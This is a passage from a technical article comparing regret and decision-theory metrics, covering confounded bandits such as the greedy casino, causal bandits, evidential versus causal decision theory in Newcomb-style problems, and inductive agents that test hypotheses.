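To estimate the figures in the last table, a researcher stops each player just before they pull a lever, records which machine they were about to play, and sends them to a machine at random. Bareinboim and colleagues call this counterfactual randomisation. With 2,000 players, there would be about 500 for each combination of intended and assigned machine. About 75 would win in each of the two groups that got the machine they wanted, and about 225 in each of the other two. The state's inspectors could have discovered this in their own trial if they had also recorded which machine each player intended to play.

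A policy can use the same procedure to learn. In the simplest algorithm in the 2026 introduction, the agent chooses at random for a fixed number of rounds, then picks the machine with the best average for the current inclination. Another version runs a separate copy of UCB for each inclination.

Some of these averages don't require an experiment. Players who follow an inclination towards machine 1 already show what machine 1 pays to people with that inclination, so watching the casino floor supplies the two figures of 0.15. With two machines, the remaining figures follow from simple algebra. The interventional mean of machine 1 is an average over both inclinations, each of which half the players have, so

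0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × E[Y₁ | inclined to machine 2],

which gives 0.45. With three machines, the same equation would have two unknowns, and a researcher without further assumptions would have to interrupt people.

It isn't always clear when to interrupt a player, who may change their mind more than once before choosing a machine. Bareinboim and colleagues use the last intention before the action. But a player who has learned to reverse every inclination may start to anticipate the reversal, so averages collected from unsuspecting players might no longer apply.

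Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested three versions of Thompson sampling on the greedy casino and a second casino with different payouts, in simulations of 1,000 rounds, repeated 1,000 times. One version ignored the inclination, and another treated it as ordinary information about the round. The third also started with the data from the casino floor and gave extra weight to the machine that looked better.

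| Version of Thompson sampling | Regret, greedy casino | Regret, second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Uses the inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also uses data from the floor | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement came from recording the inclination. The difference between the last two versions is smaller and partly reflects a head start, since only the third version could use the data from the floor.

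In the second casino, ordinary players win more often on machine 1 (40% of the time, against 15% on machine 2), but in a randomised trial machine 2 does slightly better (37.5% against 35%). Playing against the inclination is again the best policy, and it wins 45% of the time. Always playing machine 2 would therefore have a regret of 75 over 1,000 rounds. The version that ignored the inclination had a regret of 83.6, so only about 9 came from failing to settle on machine 2.

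These regrets use a demanding comparator, a player who can see both hidden factors. That player wins 45% of the time in both casinos, and a player who knows only the inclination can do as well. This won't generally be true. If a hidden coin toss decided which machine paid out and didn't affect the inclination, nobody who couldn't see the coin could win more than half the time, so every policy without access to it would have linear regret against the player who could see it.

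### One policy, two benchmarks

The next table compares policies in the greedy casino over 1,000 rounds. The fixed-machine benchmark is the 300 wins expected from always playing the same machine. The inclination-aware benchmark is the 450 wins expected from always playing against the inclination.

| Policy | Expected wins | Pseudo-regret by the formula | Shortfall from fixed-machine benchmark | Shortfall from inclination-aware benchmark |
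|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the inclination | 150 | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Choose at random | 300 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Play the other machine | 450 | 0 | −150 | 0 |

The usual formula for pseudo-regret gives all three policies a score of zero because it adds up the gaps between the machines' interventional means, which are equal here. The formula therefore measures lost reward correctly only if the policy's choices are unrelated to the hidden factors in the current round. A player who follows or reverses an inclination violates this condition.

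The last two columns rank the policies in the same order as expected wins, since each benchmark is a constant. But which policies count as good enough depends on the benchmark. A player who chooses at random has no regret against the best fixed machine, but has regret of 0.15 per round against the best inclination-aware policy, so the total grows linearly for as long as the game lasts. Thompson sampling without the inclination also has linearly growing regret against that policy, even though it is working as its designers intended.

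Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best inclination-aware policy never earns less than the best fixed arm. The reason is that an agent can always ignore its inclination and play the same arm every time. In symbols,

maxₐ Σₓ P(x) · E[Yₐ | x] ≤ Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[Yₐ | x],

which is 0.30 ≤ 0.45 in the casino. The two sides are equal if the inclination carries no information about the rewards, as in an ordinary bandit problem. They are also equal if the same arm is best whatever the inclination.

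The 2026 introduction also states that in some environments, any algorithm that ignores the inclination loses at least 0.5 per round. It cites the greedy casino as the example, but the loss there is only 0.15. A simpler casino does produce a loss of 0.5. One of its two machines always pays out and the other never does, each is equally likely to be the losing machine, and players are always drawn to the losing one. Someone who ignores the inclination wins half the time on either machine, while someone who plays against it wins every time.

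An agent that uses the inclination has more to learn, because with K arms it must estimate K averages for each of K inclinations. If the inclinations are equally common, this amounts to K separate bandit problems of T/K rounds each. The regret in each is on the order of √(K × T/K) = √T. The total is therefore about K√T, compared with √(KT) for an agent that looks for the best fixed arm. This agrees with the bound in the 2026 introduction, apart from a logarithmic factor.

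For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the two figures are 1,000 and 316. On the hardest problems, the inclination would therefore have to be worth about 0.07 per round to make up for the extra learning. In a short run, a designer might reasonably ignore the inclination.

### Deciding what to control

A causal benchmark also depends on which parts of the environment the agent is allowed to set. In a structural causal bandit, an action specifies which variables to control and what values to give them, and regret compares the agent with the best such intervention. Controlling more variables can lead to a worse outcome, as in one of the models in the 2026 introduction.

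For example, a manager might tell a clerk each day to sell or hold. Selling is right on half of the days and holding on the other half, for reasons only the clerk can see. The clerk follows the instruction when selling is right and does the opposite when holding is right. If the manager always says "sell", the clerk makes the right choice every day, but if the manager overrules the clerk and fixes the action, that action is right only half the time.

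A manager who always fixes the action can have no regret against the best fixed action and still lose 0.5 per day compared with giving the right instruction. An algorithm that considers every option would have to test nine: doing nothing, two instructions, two actions, and four combinations of instruction and action. The causal diagram alone eliminates five of them. The four combinations add nothing because the instruction no longer matters once the manager fixes the action, and doing nothing can't be better than the best instruction.

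Park and Lee measured how much such reductions help in simulations of 10,000 rounds. UCB's average regret was 247.1 on a task with nine actions and fell to 94.8 when the causal diagram reduced the choice to six. Eliminating two more actions with data from a related environment cut a different algorithm's regret from 38.1 to 13.0. The best action always remained available, so all these figures measure regret against the same comparator.

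Park and Lee also allow actions that send different values of one variable to different parts of a system. In their example, a patient's report goes to both a doctor and an AI tool. An ordinary intervention gives both the same report, while what Park and Lee call a counterfactual action gives the doctor a report of the patient's current health and the AI tool a report of the health the patient might have after taking up exercise. Unlike the inclination-aware policies in the casino, these actions don't depend on anyone's inclination.

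The best counterfactual action is never worse than the best ordinary intervention, because the agent can still send the same value everywhere. In one of Park and Lee's numerical models, the best ordinary intervention has an expected reward of 0.82, while sending separate values raises it to about 0.88. An agent that always chose the best ordinary intervention would have a regret of about 65 per 1,000 rounds, measured against the best counterfactual action.

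Park and Lee include only counterfactual actions that an experimenter could carry out. This excludes, for example, showing the same AI tool two conflicting reports and using both results for the same patient. Their theory also lets researchers randomise the reports and count a round only when a patient's report matches the chosen action. A hospital would still have to treat the other patients, so the regret over the counted rounds could understate the total loss during learning.

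### When nobody can overrule the inclination

Inclination-aware policies need a person to form an inclination and someone to record it. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between autonomy and performance. A system that replaces the human decision-maker may lose useful information, while one that keeps asking for the person's inclination isn't fully autonomous. They suggest limiting how often the system may ask. For instance, an autonomous car might request the driver's input during at most 10% of the journey.

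Medicine poses a harder problem, because knowing an inclination doesn't give anyone the power to override it. Patients can refuse a treatment, and doctors won't prescribe a drug they believe is harmful. A benchmark that assumes patients receive the best treatment for each inclination may therefore describe a policy no hospital could follow.

One alternative is to score the recommendation, which the hospital does control. Suppose there are two treatments, A and B. Of every 100 patients, 60 take whichever one the hospital recommends, and the other 40 always take A.

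| | Recovery on A | Recovery on B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 patients who follow the recommendation | 50% | 70% |
| 40 patients who always take A | 30% | 60% |

If the hospital recommends A, everyone takes it and 30 + 12 = 42 patients recover. If it recommends B, 42 + 12 = 54 recover. If everyone were forced to take B, 66 would recover. A hospital that always recommends B therefore has no regret compared with the best recommendation, but a regret of 12 per 100 patients compared with the best treatment. The regret of 12 depends on how the 40 refusers would do on B, which no trial can measure while they keep refusing.

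The hospital can estimate the effect of each recommendation by randomising the recommendations, but comparing patients by the treatment they took would bring the confounding back. If the hospital recommended A to 100 patients and B to another 100, the recovery rate would be 70% among those who took B and about 39% among those who took A. This 31-percentage-point difference is too large because the refusers, who recover less often on A, all took A.

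Records of who complied can still be used to estimate the effect of treatment on those who comply. Recommending B instead of A raises the recovery rate by 12 percentage points and changes the treatment of 60% of patients. If the recommendation affects recovery only through the treatment, and nobody does the opposite of what the hospital advises, the effect on those who comply is 12 / 0.6 = 20 percentage points. This figure doesn't apply to the patients who refuse.

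A score based on recommendations also changes when compliance does. If better advice persuaded half of the refusers to follow the recommendation, recommending B would lead to 60 recoveries instead of 54. A second hospital with patients this willing would have a regret of 6 if it achieved 54 recoveries, while the first hospital would have none for the same result.

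## Evidential metrics: scoring a policy by what its followers receive

An evidential metric scores a choice by the average reward of those who make it, E[Y | a], and a policy by the average reward of those who follow it. To score its treatments this way, the hospital no longer needs to know how 40 patients would do on a drug they refuse to take.

Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

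| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The evidential scores are the two averages. The two-boxers' evidential regret per round is the difference between them, $979,000, calculated entirely from rewards that somebody received.

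An evidential metric can't score a choice that nobody makes. In the clinic example, no young patient took the better drug, so there is no average to report. Everitt and colleagues face the same problem when they define EDT formally. An agent can't condition on an action it gives zero probability, so they require its model of the environment to give every action a nonzero probability, even those its policy never takes.

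### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis, a defender of CDT, used the question as the title of a 1981 paper. In Ahmed and Price's later version of the argument, one-boxing has the higher average return, everyone can see this in advance, and CDT therefore commits its followers to a foreseeably worse option.

Causal theorists reply that the argument compares the wrong people. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) argues that two-boxers do better both among people who walk into a room with only a thousand dollars and among people who walk into a room with the million. In each column of the table above, two-boxers get $1,000 more. Their average is lower only because most of them walked into the room without the million.

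A statistician would correct the clinic's records in this way, by comparing patients of the same age. A defender of EDT can answer that a doctor knows the patient's age and should take it into account, whereas nobody in front of an opaque box knows what is in it. But people who might carry the cat parasite don't know whether they are infected either, and most people think that petting the kitten is harmless in that case. So ignorance of the hidden factor can't be the whole reason for trusting the overall average.

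Another reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, so it is unsurprising that rational people end up poor. Greene (2018) rejects this in *Success-First Decision Theories*, because the predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. A demon that killed all followers of CDT would be different, and Greene agrees that it would be no argument against the theory. Similarly, poisoning every patient who receives a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective.

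Followers of CDT would pay to become one-boxers if they could do so early enough. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent can spend $300,000 before the prediction on a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A follower of CDT signs, takes one box and ends up with $700,000. If it assumes a 50% chance that the million is there, it would expect $501,000 without the contract. A follower of EDT expects $990,000 without the contract, so it declines. Causal theorists see nothing inconsistent in signing, because the contract influences the prediction but the later choice of boxes doesn't.

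### Success as an experimental result

Greene proposes to settle such disputes by experiment. Just as a pharmacist varies the medicine and observes the disease, a decision theorist should vary something about the agent and observe how well the agent does. These are thought experiments, and the description of the problem determines their results.

Evidential metrics need some care because a problem usually describes what the agent believes. An agent's confidence in a predictor doesn't imply that one-boxers get rich, since the predictor may be a fraud. Greene therefore imagines a situation in which the agent's beliefs match the real chances and calculates the average results.

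The results depend on what the experimenter varies. In the table below, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem lets the agent see the contents of both boxes before choosing. In the smoking case, a hidden condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless and the agent would enjoy it.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
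| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| The act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | One box | Both boxes | Abstain, unless the agent's urge already reveals the condition |
| The decision theory | Everything the theory doesn't cause | One box | One box | Smoke |

The first row corresponds to CDT and the second to EDT. In the transparent version, an agent that can see the million learns nothing about it from its own choice, so a follower of EDT takes both boxes. An accurate predictor foresees this and leaves out the million. Greene concludes that the wealth of EDT's followers in the original problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because it doesn't carry over to other cases.

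Greene prefers experiments that vary the decision theory, and calls a theory chosen for its results in them a success-first theory. The score is still the reward that followers receive, but the experimenter decides who follows which theory. Suppose the hidden condition in the smoking case also made people adopt a theory that tells them to smoke. A survey would then show more cancer among that theory's followers, but an experimenter who assigned theories at random would find no difference.

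The case for testing theories instead of acts is that being rational shouldn't put an agent at a disadvantage. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, Greene finds it odd to call the one that regularly does worse more rational. But a causal theorist can accept every result in the table and still hold that the best theory to have may recommend irrational acts.

Greene examines several existing success-first theories and finds none entirely satisfactory. Edward McClennen's agents stick to plans they made earlier, which doesn't help an agent that first learns of the prediction when it sees the boxes. Christopher Meacham's agents do what they would have bound themselves to do at the outset, before they had any evidence. On a causal reading of that rule, the best plan depends on how likely it is, without any evidence, that the prediction has yet to be made. If the predictor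 is nearly perfect and that probability is below about 0.001, planning to take both boxes has the higher expected payoff, because a certain $1,000 is worth more than less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of influencing whether the agent gets $1 million.

The method also reaches its limit when the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, because the agent's decision theory could not have influenced that forecast. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent.

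### Paying for better news

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning that its followers seek good news instead of good results. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they offer a case of their own. They think Newcomb's problem doesn't show this flaw, since other theories recommend taking only one box for reasons that have nothing to do with news.

John's captors toss a fair coin in secret. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. While he waits, a light flashes once in each of two rounds. After tails, each flash is red with probability 0.9 and green otherwise, and after heads the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. He forgets each round when it ends, and he is certain that he makes the same decision whenever he sees red. A second coin toss decides which of the two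 flashes is bright and which is dim. John now sees a dim red light. Should he pay?

The payment can't change how the coin landed, so a follower of CDT keeps the dollar. To see what a follower of EDT does, imagine 2,000 prisoners who always pay on seeing red and 2,000 who never do.

| | Payers | Non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| See a dim red light | 1,090 | 1,000 |
| Of these, will face torture | 945 | 900 |
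| Share of those who see a dim red light | 86.7% | 90% |
| Will face torture, out of all 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Given the dim red light, John's chance of torture is 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. If he minds torture enough, he should pay according to EDT. Paying is evidence that he also pays in the other round, so the light may be red only because he rigged it.

Paying helps nobody. It adds 90 people to the group that sees a dim red light, half of whom will go free, and this makes the light a weaker sign of torture. The same number of prisoners face torture in both groups, and the payers spend $2,180 between them. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument now counts against EDT.

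Because one flash is bright and the other dim, John never has the same experience twice, so the example doesn't depend on a disputed view about evidence. Some philosophers hold that when John sees a red light, all he learns about the coin comes from the fact that he sees red at least once. On that view, without the second coin, his chance of torture would be about 84% whether he pays or not, and a follower of EDT would keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein report that most experts reject the view. Readers who object to the memory loss can replace the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

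A defender of EDT could require acts to be ratifiable, meaning that an act must still look best once the agent is sure of choosing it. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that this would probably change the verdict, but they are sceptical of the requirement, partly because it rules out every available act in some cases.

The case is less damaging to an evidential metric than to EDT as a guide to single acts. An evaluator who averages over all 2,000 followers of each policy finds that not paying is better by about $1.09 per person. Paying looks better only if the evaluator averages over just the followers who saw a dim red light, and the policy affects which followers see one.

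### Deliberation that removes the correlation

Some evidential theorists deny that their theory recommends taking one box. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that the predictor must rely on something that works through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that has examined these already has the information its act would provide. It learns nothing new about the contents by taking one box, so it may as well take both. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because the agent can feel its motives before it acts.

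Let p₁ be the probability that the million is there given that the agent takes one box, and p₂ the probability given that it takes both. By the EDT formula, one box is better when

1,000,000 × p₁ > 1,000,000 × p₂ + 1,000,

which means that p₁ must exceed p₂ by more than 0.001. Deliberation therefore has to remove almost all of the correlation before a follower of EDT changes its mind.

Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would get that far. In his model, the agent becomes more confident of choosing whichever act currently looks better, and the difference between p₁ and p₂ disappears only as the agent becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent moves towards one box, and the difference shrinks as it does. When the difference reaches 0.001, the two acts tie, so the agent stops there, almost sure that it will take one box. Only an agent that starts nearly certain of taking both boxes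 ends up certain of doing so.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that a tie is no reason to stop deliberating, because the agent has more to learn about its own motives as long as its act is still evidence about the box. In Huttegger's model, p₁ and p₂ keep moving closer together however confident the agent is of either act. The agent may lean towards taking one box for a while, but once the difference between p₁ and p₂ falls below 0.001, it turns back and ends up certain of taking both.

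EDT then agrees with CDT, provided the agent expects that by the end of its deliberation neither act will give it any more evidence about the box. Huttegger describes the reconciliation as modest. The theories can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective, for example because it suspects that habit will override its decision. Critics of the tickle defence also dispute the model's assumption that deliberation removes the correlation. Isaacs and Levinstein add that the defence can't help John, because his evidence comes from what he chooses, not from an urge he might notice beforehand.

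Agreement about the act doesn't change the evidential score of the policy. If 1,000 people deliberate in Huttegger's way and take both boxes, a predictor that is right 99% of the time leaves 990 of them with $1,000 each. They receive $11,000 on average, the same as any other two-boxers.

### The next action or the whole policy

In a sequence of decisions, followers of EDT have to settle how much of their own future behaviour counts as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define two versions. Let h be the history so far, e the next observation, a the next action and π the agent's policy from now on. The agent predicts what it will see next using

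action version: P(e | h, a)

policy version: P(e | h, π).

CDT has only one version, because an action set from outside is no evidence about hidden factors, whether it is the next action or a later one.

The two versions of EDT can give opposite advice. In a longer form of the parasite example, half of all agents are infected. An agent can see a doctor, which costs 4 units of utility and prevents the illness. An untreated infection costs 10. Agents who skip the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Healthy agents always meet one, while infected agents do so only 20% of the time. As before, 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones would pet it. Of 1,000 agents who skip the doctor, then:

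| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Meet no kitten | 400 | 0 |
| Meet a kitten and don't pet it | 20 | 400 |
| Meet a kitten and pet it | 80 | 100 |

Both versions of EDT still advise against petting, but they disagree about the doctor. Under the action version, an agent that skips the doctor has a 40% chance of meeting no kitten, in which case it is infected. It has a 60% chance of meeting one, and if it then leaves the kitten alone its risk of infection is 20 in 420. The value of skipping is therefore

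0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (20/420) × (−10) ≈ −4.3,

which is worse than the doctor's −4, so the agent goes.

Under the policy version, the agent also takes into account that it would leave a kitten alone if it met one, which is evidence of good health even before any kitten appears. Everitt and colleagues calculate a value of −3.5 for skipping, so the agent stays at home. Their figure depends on a detail of the model, in which agents who meet no kitten still make a second choice, though it has no effect. Classifying agents by what they would do with a kitten gives −2 instead, because only 20% of those who would leave it alone are infected, but the agent still stays at home.

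A follower of CDT sees the doctor. Skipping the doctor and petting any kitten is worth −4.4 by the causal formula, because resolving to pet kittens doesn't cure illness.

In another example, the policy version gives the more attractive score. An agent may look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Everitt and colleagues calculate these values:

| Policy | Action version | Policy version | CDT |
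|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The policy version assigns 990,000 to taking one box whether or not the agent looks. But no follower of EDT would carry out a plan to look and then take one box, because once it has seen the contents, both versions favour taking both boxes. Everitt and colleagues accept only plans that the agent will still want to follow later, so their evidential agents avoid looking.

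An evaluator does not need to apply that restriction, because a score only has to record what a policy's followers receive. Suppose the predictor shows the contents every day for 100 days. Followers of a policy that always takes one box collect about $99,000,000 each, while those who always take both collect about $1,100,000. The evaluator gets these totals by conditioning on the whole policy. The drawback, as in the doctor example, is that a policy can also score well merely because it is common among healthy agents.

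### Promises and tests

Averages over followers can also mislead simply because different policies may have faced different decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that receives whichever number it picks from a list. Suppose the lists alternate between {0.3, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9}. The first policy always picks the largest number. The second picks the smallest number above one half if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tries the first policy only on the low lists and the second only on the high ones, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6. The second policy looks better, although it never picks a larger number than the first would from the same list.

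Testing at random would remove this bias, but it requires independent randomness, which Oesterheld and colleagues prefer not to assume. Their criterion avoids the bias by comparing the reward from following each hypothesis with the reward that hypothesis predicts for the current decision. A hypothesis that recommends picking the largest number can predict 0.4 on low lists and 0.9 on high ones, and the rewards will match those predictions whenever the agent tests it.

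An agent that meets this criterion is a boundedly rational inductive agent. Let eₜ be its estimate in round t, rₜ the reward it receives and pₜ the reward that a hypothesis promises, all between 0 and 1. The two requirements introduced earlier are then as follows.

- The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds may stay above zero only by an amount that shrinks to nothing as T grows.
- If the agent rejects a hypothesis, meaning that pₜ > eₜ, in infinitely many rounds, the sum of rₜ − pₜ over its tests of that hypothesis must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

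Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that runs an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis whose rewards keep falling short of its bids soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which eventually buys it another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so these tests don't harm the agent's long-run accuracy.

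In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one hypothesis might recommend taking one box, with an estimated reward of $1,000,000, while another recommends taking both, with an estimated reward of $1,001,000. (The dollar amounts can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.) The one-box estimate is correct in every test. The two-box estimate is higher, so the agent has to test it by taking both boxes. The predictor foresees each test and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent always receives $1,000,000 less than the estimate. The agent may therefore go on rejecting the two-box hypothesis.

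These tests can become very rare. An agent that takes both boxes only in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on makes seven tests in the first million rounds. Those tests cost the agent about $7 per round on average, and the average keeps falling.

Suppose that in every round t the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and can also calculate Lₜ. The general result is that the agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of the Lₜ.

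The proof generalises the earlier argument about the certain reward of 0.6, using a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly Lₜ.

Taking one box pays $1,000,000 every time, so the agent must average at least that amount. Taking both boxes pays only $1,000, so the agent can reach the required average only by taking one box in nearly every round. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and its errors are random, a companion theorem implies that the agent must average at least $990,000, which again requires taking one box in nearly every round.

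The criterion supports EDT here because the words "whenever the agent takes it" limit the guarantee to rounds in which the agent takes the option. A two-boxer's claim that taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more, with the same contents, doesn't affect the test because nobody received those rewards.

The criterion is myopic because it concerns only the reward from the current decision. Take again the predictor that fills each day's box according to the agent's choice the day before, and suppose that each day's offer states that choice. After a day of taking one box, taking both is certain to pay $1,001,000, so a hypothesis that promises this amount is always right. After a day of taking both, a hypothesis that promises $1,000 for taking both again is just as reliable. An agent that meets these guarantees ends up taking both boxes almost every day and earns about $1,000 a day, when it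 could have earned $1,000,000 a day by always taking one.

Agents that meet the criterion can also earn very different amounts in the same game. In a prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, two such agents can settle into almost constant cooperation, whereas learners with low external regret would end up defecting. This can happen if each player happens to defect whenever the other tests defection, so that defecting never seems more rewarding than cooperating. But the theorem that allows this outcome also allows the pair to earn only slightly more than 0.2 each.

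Because the criterion applies only in the limit, it can't score an agent after a fixed number of rounds. The amount by which an agent has overestimated its rewards so far wouldn't work as a score either, because an agent that always estimates zero never overestimates, however little it earns. Whether an agent passes also depends on which hypotheses it has to consider. To cover every hypothesis that a given amount of computing can evaluate, the agent needs slightly more computing than that.

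## How the metrics rank the same policies

All the metrics rank policies the same way in an ordinary bandit problem, where the means are fixed and nothing in the environment can predict the random choices. These are the figures for 1,000 visitors to the website with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5.

| Policy | Expected clicks | Pseudo-regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always show A | 600 | 0 |
| Show B to 80 visitors | 592 | 8 |
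| Toss a coin for each visitor | 550 | 50 |
| Always show B | 500 | 100 |

Policy regret equals external regret here. Both average about the same as pseudo-regret, because headline B would almost never get the most clicks over 1,000 visitors. A causal evaluator who imposes each policy from outside expects the clicks in the middle column. An evidential evaluator who averages what each policy's followers receive expects the same clicks.

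Each part of this agreement depends on its own condition.

| Condition | What then agrees | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Past actions don't change later rewards | External regret and policy regret | Tit-for-tat |
| Nothing hidden influences both the choice and that round's reward | Conditional and interventional means | The greedy casino |
| Each arm's mean is the same under every policy | Scores for single actions and scores for whole policies | Newcomb's problem, when the predictor reads the policy |

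Without independent random numbers, the conditional and interventional means can differ. Suppose the website showed headline A to visitors with even account numbers, and the company's own staff, who never click on anything, all had even numbers. Headline A's observed click rate would then be lower than its mean across all visitors, which would still be 0.6.

### A repeated Newcomb problem

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which only the condition about fixed means fails. The agent can randomise in a way the environment can't predict, and its past actions have no effect on later rewards. But the environment knows p, the probability that the agent takes action a₁, which corresponds to one-boxing. The rewards are

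a₁: 1/4 + p/2

a₂: 1/4 + 3p/4.

Two-boxing, a₂, pays p/4 more than a₁ whenever p is above zero. Both rewards rise with p, however, so an agent that often takes a₁ gets more from either action. Its expected reward per round is

p(1/4 + p/2) + (1 − p)(1/4 + 3p/4) = 1/4 + 3p/4 − p²/4,

which is highest at p = 1. For external regret, the rewards stay at the level that the agent's own p produced. The best fixed action is then a₂, and the regret per round is

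(1/4 + 3p/4) − (1/4 + 3p/4 − p²/4) = p²/4,

which is lowest at p = 0. Regret against the best policy is instead the 3/4 that an agent with p = 1 earns, minus the agent's own reward. The totals below are simple arithmetic from these formulas and don't appear in the paper.

| Probability of a₁ | Reward, 1,000 rounds | External regret | Regret against the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 250 | 0 |
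| 1/2 | 562.5 | 62.5 | 187.5 |
| 0 | 250 | 0 | 500 |

External regret ranks the three policies in the reverse order of reward. An agent that reduced its external regret from 250 to 0 would lose 500 units of reward. At p = 1, the comparator earns 1,000 by taking a₂ in every round, but an agent that actually took a₂ in every round would earn 250. Policy regret as Arora, Dekel and Tewari define it doesn't solve this problem, because it makes rewards depend on past actions, not on p.

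The competitive ratio, a term from computer science, is the comparator's total divided by the agent's, rather than the difference between them. It is 1.33 at p = 1, 1.11 at p = 1/2 and 1 at p = 0. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an agent minimising this ratio would also choose p = 0.

The conflict also arises when the bonus for a₂ doesn't grow with p. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which one-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing always pays 5 more. The expected reward is 5 + 5p, the external regret is 5p, and the regret against the best policy is 5 − 5p. The two regrets always add up to 5, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

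External regret can also fail to distinguish between policies at all. If both actions give a reward of 1/4 + p/2, every policy has zero external regret. Yet the total reward over 1,000 rounds still ranges from 250 at p = 0 to 750 at p = 1. Taking a₁ loses nothing, and always taking it is clearly best. Oesterheld and colleagues offer this variant among several cases they think may be more convincing than the first.

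A similar conflict can arise when an action works only if the agent uses it rarely. For example, a bluff in a card game might pay 1 if the player bluffs at most 10% of the time and 0 otherwise, while honest play always pays 0. The best policy is to bluff exactly 10% of the time, which earns 0.1 per round. Its external regret is 0.9 per round, because regret is calculated as if every further bluff would also pay 1. A player who bluffs half the time earns nothing but has no external regret.

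### Whose data the evidential score uses

In the repeated Newcomb problem, an action's evidential score depends on which agents are in the data. The next table applies the same formulas to different datasets. The combined row assumes that each of the two groups contributes half the rounds.

| Data | Average for a₁ | Average for a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Agents committed to one action | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One agent with p = 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
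| Agents with p = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.925 |
| Agents with p = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.325 |
| Agents with p = 0.9 or 0.1, combined | 0.66 | 0.385 |

An evaluator would recommend a₁ based on data from committed agents, but a₂ based on one randomising agent's log. In the combined data, a₁ looks much better even though a₂ yields a higher reward within each group, because 90% of the a₁ choices come from agents with p = 0.9, who receive high rewards whichever action they choose. The clinic's records had the same flaw, with the patients' age in place of p.

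Under EDT, an agent has to take into account everything it knows, so it can't pick whichever average it likes. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026), a statistician's defence of CDT, gives an example in which this requirement reverses EDT's advice. Half the people who face Newcomb's problem take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but can't foresee an individual's random choice. It predicts one box for the first group and two for the second, so it is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers.

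With the usual prizes, the one-boxers in this population average $800,000 and the two-boxers $201,000. But someone who has just settled on a probability of 0.8 can work out that the million is in the box, so taking one box would pay them $1,000,000 and taking both would pay $1,001,000.

Neal makes a similar point about a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which a game show's predictor is right 99% of the time. The predictor asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can tell that the opaque box is empty before she decides. She can no longer use the 99% success rate to work out what she would get by taking one box.

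An evaluator can avoid the problem by averaging over the agents who follow each policy instead of over everyone who took a given action. For p = 1, 1/2 and 0, the averages are 0.75, 0.5625 and 0.25. The evidential score then ranks policies the same way as regret against the best policy, provided each policy has some followers.

Data from a single policy can also mislead people about real systems. Bell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving probably gives better results. If the company then makes every car careful and drivers find out, they may cut the cars off more often, which would make journeys longer and remove some of the safety benefit.

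### What an agent learns by playing repeatedly

In Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent cannot settle the dispute by playing many times and keeping whichever habit pays better. Neal requires that only the money from a single episode matters and that nobody has a reason to influence later predictions. He also notes that the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought repeated play was not in the spirit of the problem. Even if repetition is allowed, what the agent learns depends on what the predictor forecasts and on how the agent keeps its records.

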